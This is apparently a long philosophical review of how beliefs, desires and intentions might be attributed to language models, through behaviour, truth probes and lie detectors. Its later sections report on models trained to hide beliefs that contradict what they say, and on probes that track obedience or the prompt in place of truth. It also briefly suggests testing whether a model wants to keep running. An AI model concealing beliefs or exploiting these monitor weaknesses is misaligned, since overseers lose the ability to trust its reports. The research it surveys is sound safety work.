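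Nor is there anything special about 0.5. A credence of 0.2 fits if money is worth 6 times as much in the rain, and a credence of 0.9 fits if it is worth a sixth as much. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general proof. Start with credences *p* and utilities *u*, and choose almost any other credences *c* (they must be above zero wherever *p* is). Then multiply the utility of each outcome *x* in each state of the world *s* by *p*(*s*)/*c*(*s*). The new credence cancels out:

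*c*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*c*(*s*)] × *u*(*x*) = *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*).

Every option keeps its old expected utility, so the agent's preferences can't tell us which credences it has.

This doesn't contradict Savage's theorem, which fixes the credences only among readings that give an outcome the same utility in every state. On both readings, our agent meets Savage's requirement to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, since it prefers more money to less in any weather. That requirement doesn't limit how much more a pound is worth to the agent in the rain.

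Some rival readings differ only in notation. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that we could replace every credence *p* with 9*p* + 1, as long as we subtract 1 again before multiplying by utilities. Rain then gets 6.4 and dry weather 4.6, and both options score 54. This is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* counts it as another way of writing the same credences. The taxi reading differs in more than notation. The agent thinks rain more likely than dry weather on the first reading and thinks them equally likely on the second, so no change of units could turn one reading into the other.

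Whether this matters depends on what credences are. Constructivists think credences are only a way of describing patterns in preferences, so the two readings describe the same facts. Realists think credences are psychologically real and help to cause preferences, in which case the readings make conflicting claims about the agent. The realists seem to have a point in cases like medicine. If a doctor orders a test, the patient may want to know whether she thinks the disease is likely or just dreads missing it, so that he can combine her probabilities with his own values.

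An interpretationist can first look at behaviour other than bets. Suppose the agent can seed the clouds and make rain more likely. On the first reading, how much it wants rain shouldn't depend on how much money it has, but on the second, it should want rain more as it gets richer, because each pound is worth 50% more when it rains. Charity also favours the 0.6 reading if the agent has just seen a forecast giving a 60% chance of rain and has no particular use for money in the wet. Both replies work well for rain, but each needs a further assumption. For example, the first needs the agent's dislike of getting wet not to grow with its wealth, and the second needs the agent to trust forecasts.

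The interpretationist can also accept some indeterminacy, as Dennett and Davidson both did. Byrne suggests that if two interpretations are equally good and only one attributes a certain belief, the ideal interpreter should conclude that it is indeterminate whether the subject has the belief, rather than pick one interpretation. The interpreter then treats physically identical subjects in identical surroundings alike, as it must if the physical facts settle the mental ones.

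This isn't good enough for Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, who assume that there is a fact about what an agent believes. They argue that interpretation based on existing decision theories either leaves the correct interpretation open, doesn't apply to ordinary agents, or relies on information that the interpreter couldn't have. They also mention a stranger rival, Robbie Williams's "bubble" interpretation, on which an agent has hardly any credence in events beyond its immediate surroundings and doesn't care about them. We would all reject this interpretation of a friend, but probably because it is uncharitable rather than because of anything she did.

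### Other meanings for the same words

The rain bets also require the agent to understand what it is betting on. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, this is why Davidson eventually decided that Ramsey's method was no use as a starting point. The interpreter has to describe the bets in sentences that the agent understands, and so has to know the agent's language already. But Davidson had argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that nobody can work out a speaker's language without also working out the speaker's beliefs. A change in the beliefs attributed to the agent can then be offset by a change in the meanings attributed to its words, just as a change in credence can be offset by a change in utility.

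Quine thought that a linguist could listen to speakers indefinitely without settling what their words mean. Whenever a rabbit is in view, an undetached part of a rabbit is too, so speakers who assent to "Gavagai" could be talking about either. Pointing twice at one rabbit and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that wouldn't settle the matter, because the linguist would first have to translate "the same as". If they translate it as "part of the same rabbit as", the answers fit the rabbit-part reading too. Byrne notes that the translator in this argument could be God, so the problem isn't ignorance of the right translation. Quine thought that meanings would have to depend on dispositions to behave, and since he found that these dispositions don't settle them, he concluded that there are no facts about meaning.

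Davidson had a similar example about people and their shadows, which we can adapt to the budget file. Suppose every file on the computer has exactly one backup, stored on another disk. We normally take "the budget" to refer to the file and "is in the archive folder" to be true of whatever is in that folder. But we could take "the budget" to refer to the backup, and "is in the archive folder" to be true of any backup whose original is in the folder. The sentence "The budget is in the archive folder" would then be true in the same circumstances as before. If we reinterpret all the model's other words to match, none of its outputs or actions can be evidence for one reading over the other.

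Davidson thought this was harmless, because every sentence keeps its truth conditions. That is a good reply if propositions are sets of possible worlds, since both readings then attribute the same belief. But if propositions are structures made of concepts, the two readings attribute different beliefs, one about a file and one about a backup.

Indeterminacy of either kind would be awkward for thought logging. From the same behaviour, one logger might record that a model gives rain a credence of 0.6, and another that it gives rain a credence of 0.5 and needs money more when it rains. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises this worry about thought logs and predicts that it will remain even when an interpretation has to make sense of a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour.

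Internal facts could help interpret the rain bets, depending on what researchers find. Suppose one activation pattern follows the forecast, another follows the model's need for a taxi, and editing either changes the bets in the expected way. Suppose the first pattern also controls whether the model advises people to take an umbrella. This would be good evidence for dividing the model's motives into a particular credence and a particular utility. But the network might compute only the product of the two, and then nothing inside it would correspond to the difference between the readings. Even if researchers found two separate patterns, they would need a theory of content to call the first one a credence, and a further rule to convert its strength into 0.6.

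Internal evidence can also narrow down what a state is about. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, compares this to the old question of whether a toad's visual system represents flies, shadows or nutritious things. Increasingly specific experiments have made progress on that question, and he sees the discovery that the Othello network represents tiles as "mine" and "yours" as progress of the same kind. Such experiments work when the rival readings predict different things. When the turn changes, a black tile stays black but switches between "mine" and "yours", so an experiment can distinguish the two readings. But a state that occurs when the budget is in the archive folder also occurs when the backup has its original there. To conclude that the state is about the budget file rather than the backup, we need a principle,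 for instance that a state is about whatever normally causes it. Internal facts therefore add constraints, often useful ones, but we still need a principle for deciding which constraints count.

### The right behaviour from the wrong source

Behaviour may fail to settle whether a system has any attitudes at all, as well as which ones it has. Byrne discusses a case from Christopher Peacocke, who imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The Martians have given the computer a vast but finite list of conditionals specifying what a typical human would do, given any past history and current stimulation. The Body, as Peacocke called it, therefore behaves exactly like a person in all circumstances. He held that it is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

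Byrne finds this verdict debatable and thinks the Martians make the example misleading. If it mattered that thinking beings control the Body, an interpreter would have to find out whether the Martians think. But they might be puppets of the Venusians, who might be puppets of the Plutonians, and so on. Byrne suggests shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the Body's head, which he thinks should make no difference to what we say about the Body's mental life. It might still bother us that the Body works from a list.

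Ned Block's lookup table stores a sensible reply to everything a person could say at every point in a conversation of limited length. If a person could sensibly say 1,000 things at each of ten turns, the table would need about 10³⁰ replies for the last turn alone. Nobody could build it, but it is logically possible. If someone mentions early on that her sister is called Ana and later asks for the name, the table returns "Ana", the reply stored for that point in that conversation. Changing this entry to "Eva" would leave the table's answers to every other question about the sister the same, whereas we would expect a single change of belief to affect many answers.

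Grzankowski uses the table in his argument against judging a model by its behaviour alone. He is replying to Bubeck and colleagues, who concluded from GPT-4's performance on a wide range of tasks that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. His subject is intelligence and understanding, but his objections apply equally to belief. One objection is that the tests were borrowed from work on humans and animals. When a crow bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle, we have independent reasons, from evolution and brain studies, to think that something like our own thinking is going on. We don't have such reasons for a language model, which, unlike crows and children, has also been exposed to an enormous amount of text.

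His other objection is that a system can mimic understanding. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was reading cues from people who knew the answers. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Unlike the table, the octopus is flexible and can learn. Grzankowski thinks it still doesn't understand English, because the meaning of a word like "coconut" plays no part in how it handles the signal. In his view, a thinker's internal states must guide its behaviour by virtue of what they represent.

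He gives a real example of a model that falls short. Suppose a sentence begins with John and Mary going shopping, then names John again as the one handing over some milk, and breaks off just before the recipient's name. The language model GPT-2 Small outputs "Mary", as a person would. Researchers who traced the computation found that some parts of the network detect which name has appeared twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining one. This procedure requires no knowledge of what giving is.

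This is a good argument for looking inside, but a weaker one against interpretationism. If a sentence mentioned John and Mary twice each before John handed over the milk, the procedure would give no basis for choosing a name, but anyone who understands giving would still say "Mary". Investigators exposed Clever Hans by putting blinders on him and varying whether the questioner knew the answer, which Grzankowski acknowledges were just more observations of behaviour. He also imagines two models that never approve a mortgage for a Hispanic applicant. One uses a representation of ethnicity, while the other tracks a financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic. Testing the models on made-up applicants who have that property but aren't Hispanic would show which is which. In all these cases, more behavioural evidence would correct the mistake, though looking inside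 may be the quickest way to find out which test to run. Only the Body and the lookup table, which are stipulated to behave like a person, could pass every behavioural test.

The interpretationist can say that the Body and the table have beliefs. This is consistent, and we might feel better about it if we remember that somebody had to think of each reply in the table. Still, many people will find it easier to give up interpretationism than to accept that a table has beliefs.

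The alternative is to add a condition on internal organisation. Byrne points out that interpretationism needn't be a form of behaviourism, because we can allow the ideal interpreter to know any inner facts that would rule out belief. How large a concession this is depends on how demanding the condition is. If it excludes only giant tables, the concession is very small. Grzankowski mentions estimates that GPT-4 has about 1.7 trillion parameters, far too few to store 10³⁰ replies. Any real system that can hold a varied conversation must reuse its parts in some way, and we can know this without examining them.

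But the procedure in GPT-2 Small reuses its parts too. To exclude systems that rely entirely on such shortcuts, the interpretationist would have to specify what kind of inner process is good enough. Grzankowski requires that states guide behaviour because of what they represent, but this is close to representationalism. Attributions would also become provisional. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, would no longer count as a believer just because he behaves like one, since his head might contain the wrong sort of machinery. This is a serious loss, because both Dennett and Davidson thought that an interpreter didn't need to look inside anyone's head.

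In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita would rather stop describing models in mental terms, because he thinks these terms suggest that models have the psychology of living things. He also objects that Chalmers's quasi-beliefs could miss rich internal states that human psychology doesn't cover. He describes a belief-like state as a relation between a query, a base of stored information and an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. But the lookup table also receives a query, consults stored information and produces an output, and its programmers could add a degree of certainty to each reply. DeVita's description avoids calling the table a believer, but it doesn't seem to distinguish the table from a system that works out its answers.

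### Behaviour that changes with the question

The Body and the table match a person's behaviour in every possible circumstance, but real interpreters see only what actually happens. Byrne gives the example of someone who glimpses a rabbit on a walk, gives no sign of it and soon forgets. The walker briefly believed there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knew only their actual behaviour would have no reason to attribute that belief. The interpreter would also need to know what the walker would have done in other circumstances, for example that they would have told a rabbit hunter about it. Byrne objects that people don't have vast amounts of such knowledge about one another, so an ideal interpreter who had it would no longer be an idealised version of us.

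Language models make this problem more manageable because researchers can put different questions to copies of one conversation, as Smolin and Wilder did. They can't do this with a walker in a forest. But the copies may give inconsistent answers, and the researchers then have to decide which answer, if any, shows what the model believed. A question can also change the belief it is supposed to reveal. In another of Byrne's examples, someone believes, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him, but would stop believing it as soon as an interpreter arrived.

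The form of a question can matter a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, and the models could usually answer open-ended questions about the people but not yes-or-no ones. If a biography says that Maria likes pizza best, such a model hardly has the full belief that she does. But we should still attribute something to it, because something explains why it gets the open-ended questions right. It would be useful to know whether the model can answer yes-or-no questions about facts it learned earlier in training. If it can't, it probably has trouble with the question format. If it can, its grasp of the new facts is probably narrower, perhaps just a tendency to produce "pizza" after certain words. We could also ask the model to order dinner for Maria and see whether it chooses pizza.

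The order of the options can also affect a model's choice, so Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders when they fitted utilities to models' choices. But pooling the two orders can hide the effect of order. If a model picks a parrot over a bicycle 90% of the time when the parrot comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, its pooled figure is 60%. A model that picks the parrot 60% of the time in either position has the same pooled figure, so a fit to the pooled choices would give both models the same mild preference for parrots. Yet the first model will usually choose the bicycle when the parrot is listed second. We could describe it as having a mild preference for parrots and a strong habit of picking whatever comes first. A model that always picked the first option would have a pooled figure of 50% for every pair and would look indifferent between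 all the outcomes.

These inconsistencies revive Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's objection that decision-theoretic interpretation may not apply to ordinary agents, since an agent whose preferences change with the wording isn't coherent enough for the theorems. Interpretationists usually reply that an agent can have beliefs without being perfectly consistent. People are more willing to accept an operation when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about operations. Chalmers's "core of consistency" is a version of this reply for language models.

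The rain bet shows how an interpreter might apply it. Suppose the agent values the bet at £5 under one description and £7 under another. If money is worth the same to it in all weather, its answers indicate a credence in rain of 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. We can't attribute an exact credence, but we can still say the agent thinks rain at least as likely as dry weather, since that holds under both descriptions. If it valued the bet at £2 under a third description, we couldn't attribute even that. The more inconsistent an agent is, the less we can attribute to it, but only an agent that was inconsistent about everything would have no beliefs at all.

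This seems right, but it makes indeterminacy worse. If the interpreter looks for the best fit rather than a perfect one, the theorems no longer guarantee that only one set of credences fits best, even if money is worth the same in all weather. The interpreter also has to decide which variation is noise. The agent that gave two different values might have a fixed credence of 0.6 and report it unreliably. Or it might have taken something in the second description as a hint that rain was coming and changed its mind. An interpreter could test for this by asking about umbrellas after each description, since an agent that had changed its mind should be readier to take one after the second. But if its answers about umbrellas also depended on the wording, the interpreter would have the same problem.

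## What activations alone leave unsettled

If an agent's answers don't show whether it has changed its mind about the rain, an interpreter might hope to find out from its activations. The obvious tool is a truth probe, which classifies statements in general as true or false rather than detecting one particular fact. Researchers train it on many sentences labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They can then give the model "It will rain this afternoon" and see how the probe classifies it.

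Even if the probe sorts 95% of new sentences correctly, it may not have found the model's beliefs. The model might not use the information the probe reads. Or the probe might detect something that correlates with truth in the list, such as how common a statement is. People write that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they write that Lyon is, so a probe that detects familiar sentences would do well.

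The labels are also a problem because they record what the researchers think is true. If a model has false beliefs about 5% of the sentences, a probe that detects its beliefs perfectly will score 95%, and a probe that scores 100% is detecting something else. Above a certain score, further gains suggest that the probe is detecting the model's beliefs less accurately, but nobody can identify that score without already knowing what the model believes.

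### Four criteria for a belief representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set out what else we should ask of a candidate. They chose to look inside models because they thought the behavioural evidence was too thin. A model can't collect its winnings from a bet, and might not want them. Smolin and Wilder have since learned more from models' answers than this would suggest, but the criteria don't depend on it. Each is a matter of degree:

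- *Accuracy*: what the probe decodes is mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs fit together. They survive rewording, and they extend to sentences built with "not" and "and".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding works on different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation in producing its output, as a believer relies on a belief.

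The accuracy requirement applies the principle of charity to probes. A radical interpreter starts with simple questions, such as whether it is raining, and leaves questions about monetary policy for later. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise want to test probes on settled questions that a capable model should get right. But on settled questions, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "accepted by scientists", so a probe that tracks either of those would also pass. The sentences that might separate these properties, such as one about whether most people benefit from multivitamins, are hard to label with confidence, and they are also the ones on which we would most like to know what a model thinks.

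We can test whether a probe's outputs are coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if a probe gives "even" a probability of 0.7 and "odd" 0.6, its outputs are incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. But many things other than belief are also coherent, so passing this test doesn't show that a probe measures belief. For example, a probe that tracked what is true in some other possible world would be perfectly coherent.

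Uniformity across subjects mainly helps us measure a model's beliefs. If one direction in the activations separates true from false sentences about cities, plants and job applicants, we can use it on subjects for which we have no labels. If the direction is reversed for plants, the model could still have beliefs about plants, but a probe trained on cities would give the opposite of each one. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this criterion goes against the spirit of theories on which belief needs no internal representation. An interpretationist can treat uniformity as a requirement for a good measuring instrument rather than for having beliefs.

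Requiring that the model use a representation would rule out information that it encodes but ignores. In one imagined example, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher shifts the model's activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. Such tests are harder to interpret than the ones for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. In a grammar test, changing the model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely to follow than "are". But a model with the goal of misleading someone about umbrellas needs accurate beliefs about them as much as an honest one does, and would use them differently.

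### Negated sentences and the second direction

The first truth probes did well on accuracy and badly on coherence. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled sentences and reported high accuracy. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels and searched for a pattern that gave coherent verdicts. Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. They used LLaMA 30b, according to their post about the work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

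Azaria and Mitchell's sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a dataset of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would give about 50%. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). In sufficiently large models, they found a direction that separated true from false sentences and carried over from one dataset to another. By editing activations along it, they could change whether a model treated a statement as true. But the direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated sentences, even when both were about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this difference as weak evidence against uniformity.

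Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the difference by finding two directions. One separates true from false sentences of both kinds. The other depends on polarity, and points one way for affirmative sentences and the opposite way for negated ones. Some made-up numbers show why this would defeat an early probe. Suppose the activations along the two directions are as follows:

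| Sentence | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences might add both numbers and classify positive sums as true. It would then get every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence would learn to give no weight to the polarity-sensitive number. Bürger and colleagues report that their classifier distinguished true from false simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex, realistic lies with 95% accuracy.

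Friedman and Duede think that an extra truth direction would make models very unlike us, especially if a model seldom used it. But the direction could also reflect an ordinary way of evaluating a negated sentence, which is to consider it without the negation first. In the table, the polarity-sensitive number is positive exactly when the sentence would be true without its "not". Someone checking whether "Penguins cannot fly" is true may well start by asking whether penguins can fly. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers, which also fits the idea that a model evaluates the simple parts first.

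### What lie detectors detect

In a later, harsher test, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When the models lied because a prompt had given them a motive, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, every detector based on activations or output probabilities was much less accurate. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning remained accurate, averaging 0.82 over lies and honest answers. That result was partly an artefact, because Cooney had used the same kind of evidence, the written reasoning, to confirm that the models had the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

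In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) investigated what such probes track instead of truth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models to questions such as "Does the Earth travel around the Sun once each year?" Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks the incorrect answer higher.

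Most earlier probes seemed to do well. But the correct answers always followed the assistant's prompt and the incorrect ones a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers placed after the character's prompt. They also built a test that set obedience against truth. For instance, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is incorrect but obeys it. These are some of their results for Llama 3.3 70B:

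| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements on their own | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a conversation | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
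| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 on the last test means that the probe nearly always ranked the wrong number in the right brackets higher. It was apparently detecting obedience, which usually accompanies truth because developers train models to be honest. The researchers built their own probe by adding questions to the training data on which the instructions called for the false answer, so its success on a test of obedience against truth is unsurprising. Its top performance on the characters is better evidence because they were not in its training data.

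Other confusions probably remain. Von Klinski and colleagues ran two further tests, one on how likely an answer was and one on whether a character privately believed it. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

They also had to decide whose beliefs a probe should detect. They chose the default assistant's, so they counted a probe as failing if its output followed the flat-earther's view. An interpretationist who attributes beliefs to the character might count the same probe as a success. The experiment also included only questions that the assistant had answered correctly, so the assistant's beliefs matched the truth on every question. It therefore can't distinguish a probe for the assistant's beliefs from a probe for the truth. The two could differ, since Bazzani and Mossing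 found information in activations that a model couldn't report. Separating them would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede argue that even if a probe passed every test of this kind, the model might only accept what the probe detects without believing it, as a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent. Like beliefs, the things people accept guide what they do, span many subjects, have to be fairly coherent and may well be true. Acceptance could therefore satisfy all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

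The difference shows only when the stakes and the evidence change, so a probe that matches activations to the labels "true" and "false" on a list of sentences cannot detect it. Friedman and Duede think that designing a dataset that would reveal the difference is a research task in itself. Some philosophers also hold that a person's beliefs are fragmented, so that the person draws on different beliefs in different situations. If models are like that, a reading could be correct in one situation and still be a poor guide to the model's beliefs in the next.

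Friedman and Duede have a similar worry about desire. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein suggested that representationalists can interpret models more easily than interpretationists can, because we have limited evidence about models' behaviour but "perfect internal access". Friedman and Duede doubt that this access is enough. They point to Timothy Schroeder's account of desire, which Cappelen and Dever adopt in *Going Whole Hog*. It lists eight features, and a system has desires if it has enough of them. For example, a system that desires something tends to do what it believes will bring it about, to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening, to believe that it is good, and to notice information that bears on it. Systems also tend to desire what they need to survive. A researcher could look for internal signs of some of these features. But to find out whether a model wants to keep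 running, it seems more direct to give it choices that affect whether it will, and see what it does.

Iwan Williams's paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* uses a theory of intention that goes back to Michael Bratman. On this theory, intentions have the function of making the world match their content. Intentions can concern the distant future, and they can be abstract enough for many different outcomes to satisfy them. They also commit an agent to a course of action and form part of larger plans.

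Williams examined two kinds of internal state. A *function vector* carries a task. If a prompt pairs several words with their opposites, researchers can extract a pattern of activations that makes the model produce opposites. An *output feature* directly affects the probability of a particular token, such as the rhyme word that a model represents before it writes the line. Williams concludes that both plausibly have the right function and can be abstract, and that both can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. Commitment is more doubtful, because when a model is heading for "hat" as its rhyme, "cat" often continues to influence what it writes.

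Friedman and Duede reply that people have backup plans too. Someone who has decided to take the train may walk to the station past the bus stop, and we don't conclude that she is undecided. To know whether "cat" is a fallback or a sign of indecision, we would have to see what the model does when its first plan fails. That is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from a single kind of experiment. But the obvious way to make the first plan fail is to intervene internally, by suppressing the representation of "hat" halfway through the line.

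### Feathers, fish and the "Chomsky module"

Friedman and Duede modelled their argument on *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), in which John Krakauer and colleagues criticised neuroscientists for concentrating on circuits and neglecting behaviour. Krakauer's group doubted that anyone would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation, since only someone who has seen birds flapping their wings knows what to ask about feathers.

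Their more detailed example is about weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark with an electric field. When two of these fish meet, each changes its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists had mapped this response by applying electrical signals across the whole fish. Then they watched fish catching prey and realised that signals covering the whole fish were mainly communication, while prey produced signals over only a small area. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. The scientists learned what to look for by studying behaviour, but they found the mechanism inside the fish, so the example supports studying behaviour first and gives no reason to stop there. Friedman and Duede themselves say that internal methods may produce important results, though not the largest part of the explanation.

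For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They cite Geng and colleagues' *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), which asked models for their opinions on matters such as banning single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had read about the issue or debated it, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede like that one can report this result without claiming that models have beliefs. Such a report may be enough for predicting what a model will do, but it leaves open whether the model changed its mind or just went along with the last thing it read.

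According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever go further and hold that the results of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal mechanisms) are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states. To argue for this, they imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what the brain does but isn't directly involved in its neural circuits. Techniques that highlight firing neurons would never reveal the module, but we would need it to explain how the brain works.

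A language model has no obvious counterpart to this. Its output depends on the input, the weights, the activations and the software that picks the tokens, and researchers with full access can inspect all of these. A rule might be spread so thinly across the network that current methods can't find it, but that would be a limitation of the methods. The conclusion is also less damaging than it sounds, because a sign can be useful evidence without being necessary or sufficient for what it indicates. Doctors take people's temperatures even though some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes.

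### Changing the stakes while reading the activations

Friedman and Duede are right about a probe that researchers train and read in a single setting. But researchers can also vary the stakes and the evidence while they read the probe and edit the activations.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did something close to this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, although they don't describe it as a test for acceptance. They had models play 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and chose false statements that the character would have believed, for example that light waves travel through an invisible aether. They scaled a truth probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised these falsehoods' scores by only 0.05. They also had the model assert a statement, then told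 it that many experts disagreed. It defended the falsehoods 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have believed. A more intensive kind of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the falsehoods 62% of the time.

The lightly trained model looks very much like an actor who accepts certain claims for the sake of the part. The probe's scores also weakly predicted which individual statements the model would defend. It defended about 7% of statements whose scores were one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The researchers admit that the probe may track how plausible a statement sounds. Their challenge isn't a pure test either, because expert disagreement is evidence that a real believer should take into some account. A better experiment would vary the evidence and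 the stakes separately, as Friedman and Duede recommend, and read the activations each time.

Activations could help us interpret what a model does when the stakes change. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that the budget is in the archive folder. Checking the file before sending it takes 1 unit of effort, and sending the wrong file causes a loss of 5 units. Without checking, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the effort of checking, so the model shouldn't check. If the wrong file would reveal everybody's salary and sending it would cause a loss of 50, the expected loss is 5, and the model should check. Its behaviour changes with the stakes, although its belief stays the same. A model that merely accepted the proposition while little depended on it might behave the same way. If a reading of the activations stayed at 0.9 as the stakes rose, that would favour belief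 over mere acceptance, provided somebody had already shown that the reading guides the model's choices as a credence would.

This proviso makes behaviour relevant again, because we learn what a probe measures by comparing its readings with what the model does. Friedman and Duede could fairly say that this was their point. But people once had to check thermometers against ice, boiling water and their own sense of warmth, and we can still use thermometers to learn things that we can't feel. Researchers could check a probe for the budget's location against which folder the model opens in a thousand conversations, then use it in conversations where the model hasn't yet opened anything.

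The new conversations may differ from the old ones in a way that affects a probe's accuracy. Two of the probes in the table above ranked answers well when each answer followed its own prompt, but did worse than chance when both followed the character's prompt. Hidden beliefs may be the hardest case, because a model that conceals a belief also doesn't show much of the behaviour researchers would need to calibrate a probe for it. The sharp drop in accuracy that Cooney saw was on models trained to have hidden beliefs.

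### Content that depends on the surroundings

Two copies of the budget model can have the same activations but beliefs about different files. This illustrates externalism, the view that the content of a mental state depends partly on the environment. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the oceans looks and behaves like water but is XYZ instead of H₂O. Someone on Earth believes there is water in the ocean. Their double on Twin Earth uses the same words and is the same inside in every way that matters, but has a belief about XYZ, and no probe or intervention could distinguish the two beliefs.

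Chalmers offers three ways for propositional interpretability to accommodate this:

- Interpreters can include facts about the environment in what they start from. It isn't obvious in advance how to specify those facts, however, and sometimes nobody knows them.
- They can look only for *narrow content*, which depends on a system's internal states alone. Chalmers has argued that all mental states have narrow content as well as the kind that depends on the environment, and he thinks it may be enough for many purposes.
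- They can use environmental facts where these are available and fall back on relatively narrow descriptions where they aren't.

Narrow content is enough to predict that both doubles will reach for a glass when they are thirsty. It is less useful for judging whether a model sent the right budget, since that depends on which file the model's belief was about. The compromise seems the most practical for AI systems, because developers usually know which computer a model is working on.

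Externalism gives the interpretationist no advantage if the evidence is only a record of sounds and movements, because the two doubles produce the same record. Davidson's interpreter avoids this problem by also noticing that it is raining near Kurt, and someone reading activations can observe the surroundings too.

For a language model, it is less clear whether the surroundings that count are the ones in which it now runs or the ones its training text described. Suppose developers on Earth and Twin Earth train networks on text that matches word for word, and end up with identical weights. Someone then moves the Earth model to Twin Earth. Chalmers suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they are trained on. If so, the model's beliefs about "water" are still about H₂O, and an interpreter who examined its activations and new surroundings, but not its history,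 would get them wrong.

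## Cases in which behaviour and activations point to different beliefs

We usually know much more about what people do than about what happens in their brains, but the reverse may be true of language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that behavioural evidence is much more limited for models than for people, but that we have perfect access to models' internals. They conclude that a representationalist can find out whether models have beliefs more easily than an interpretationist can.

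They think there is already quite strong evidence that models have internal representations. They draw on several philosophical theories to look for internal states that carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, have a structure that matches what they represent, and result from a process of selection such as evolution or training. The Othello network does well on several of these conditions. Probes misread the squares of its board only 1.7% of the time. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and the training data left out all games that began with one of them. The network did just as well on those games, so it can't simply have memorised them.

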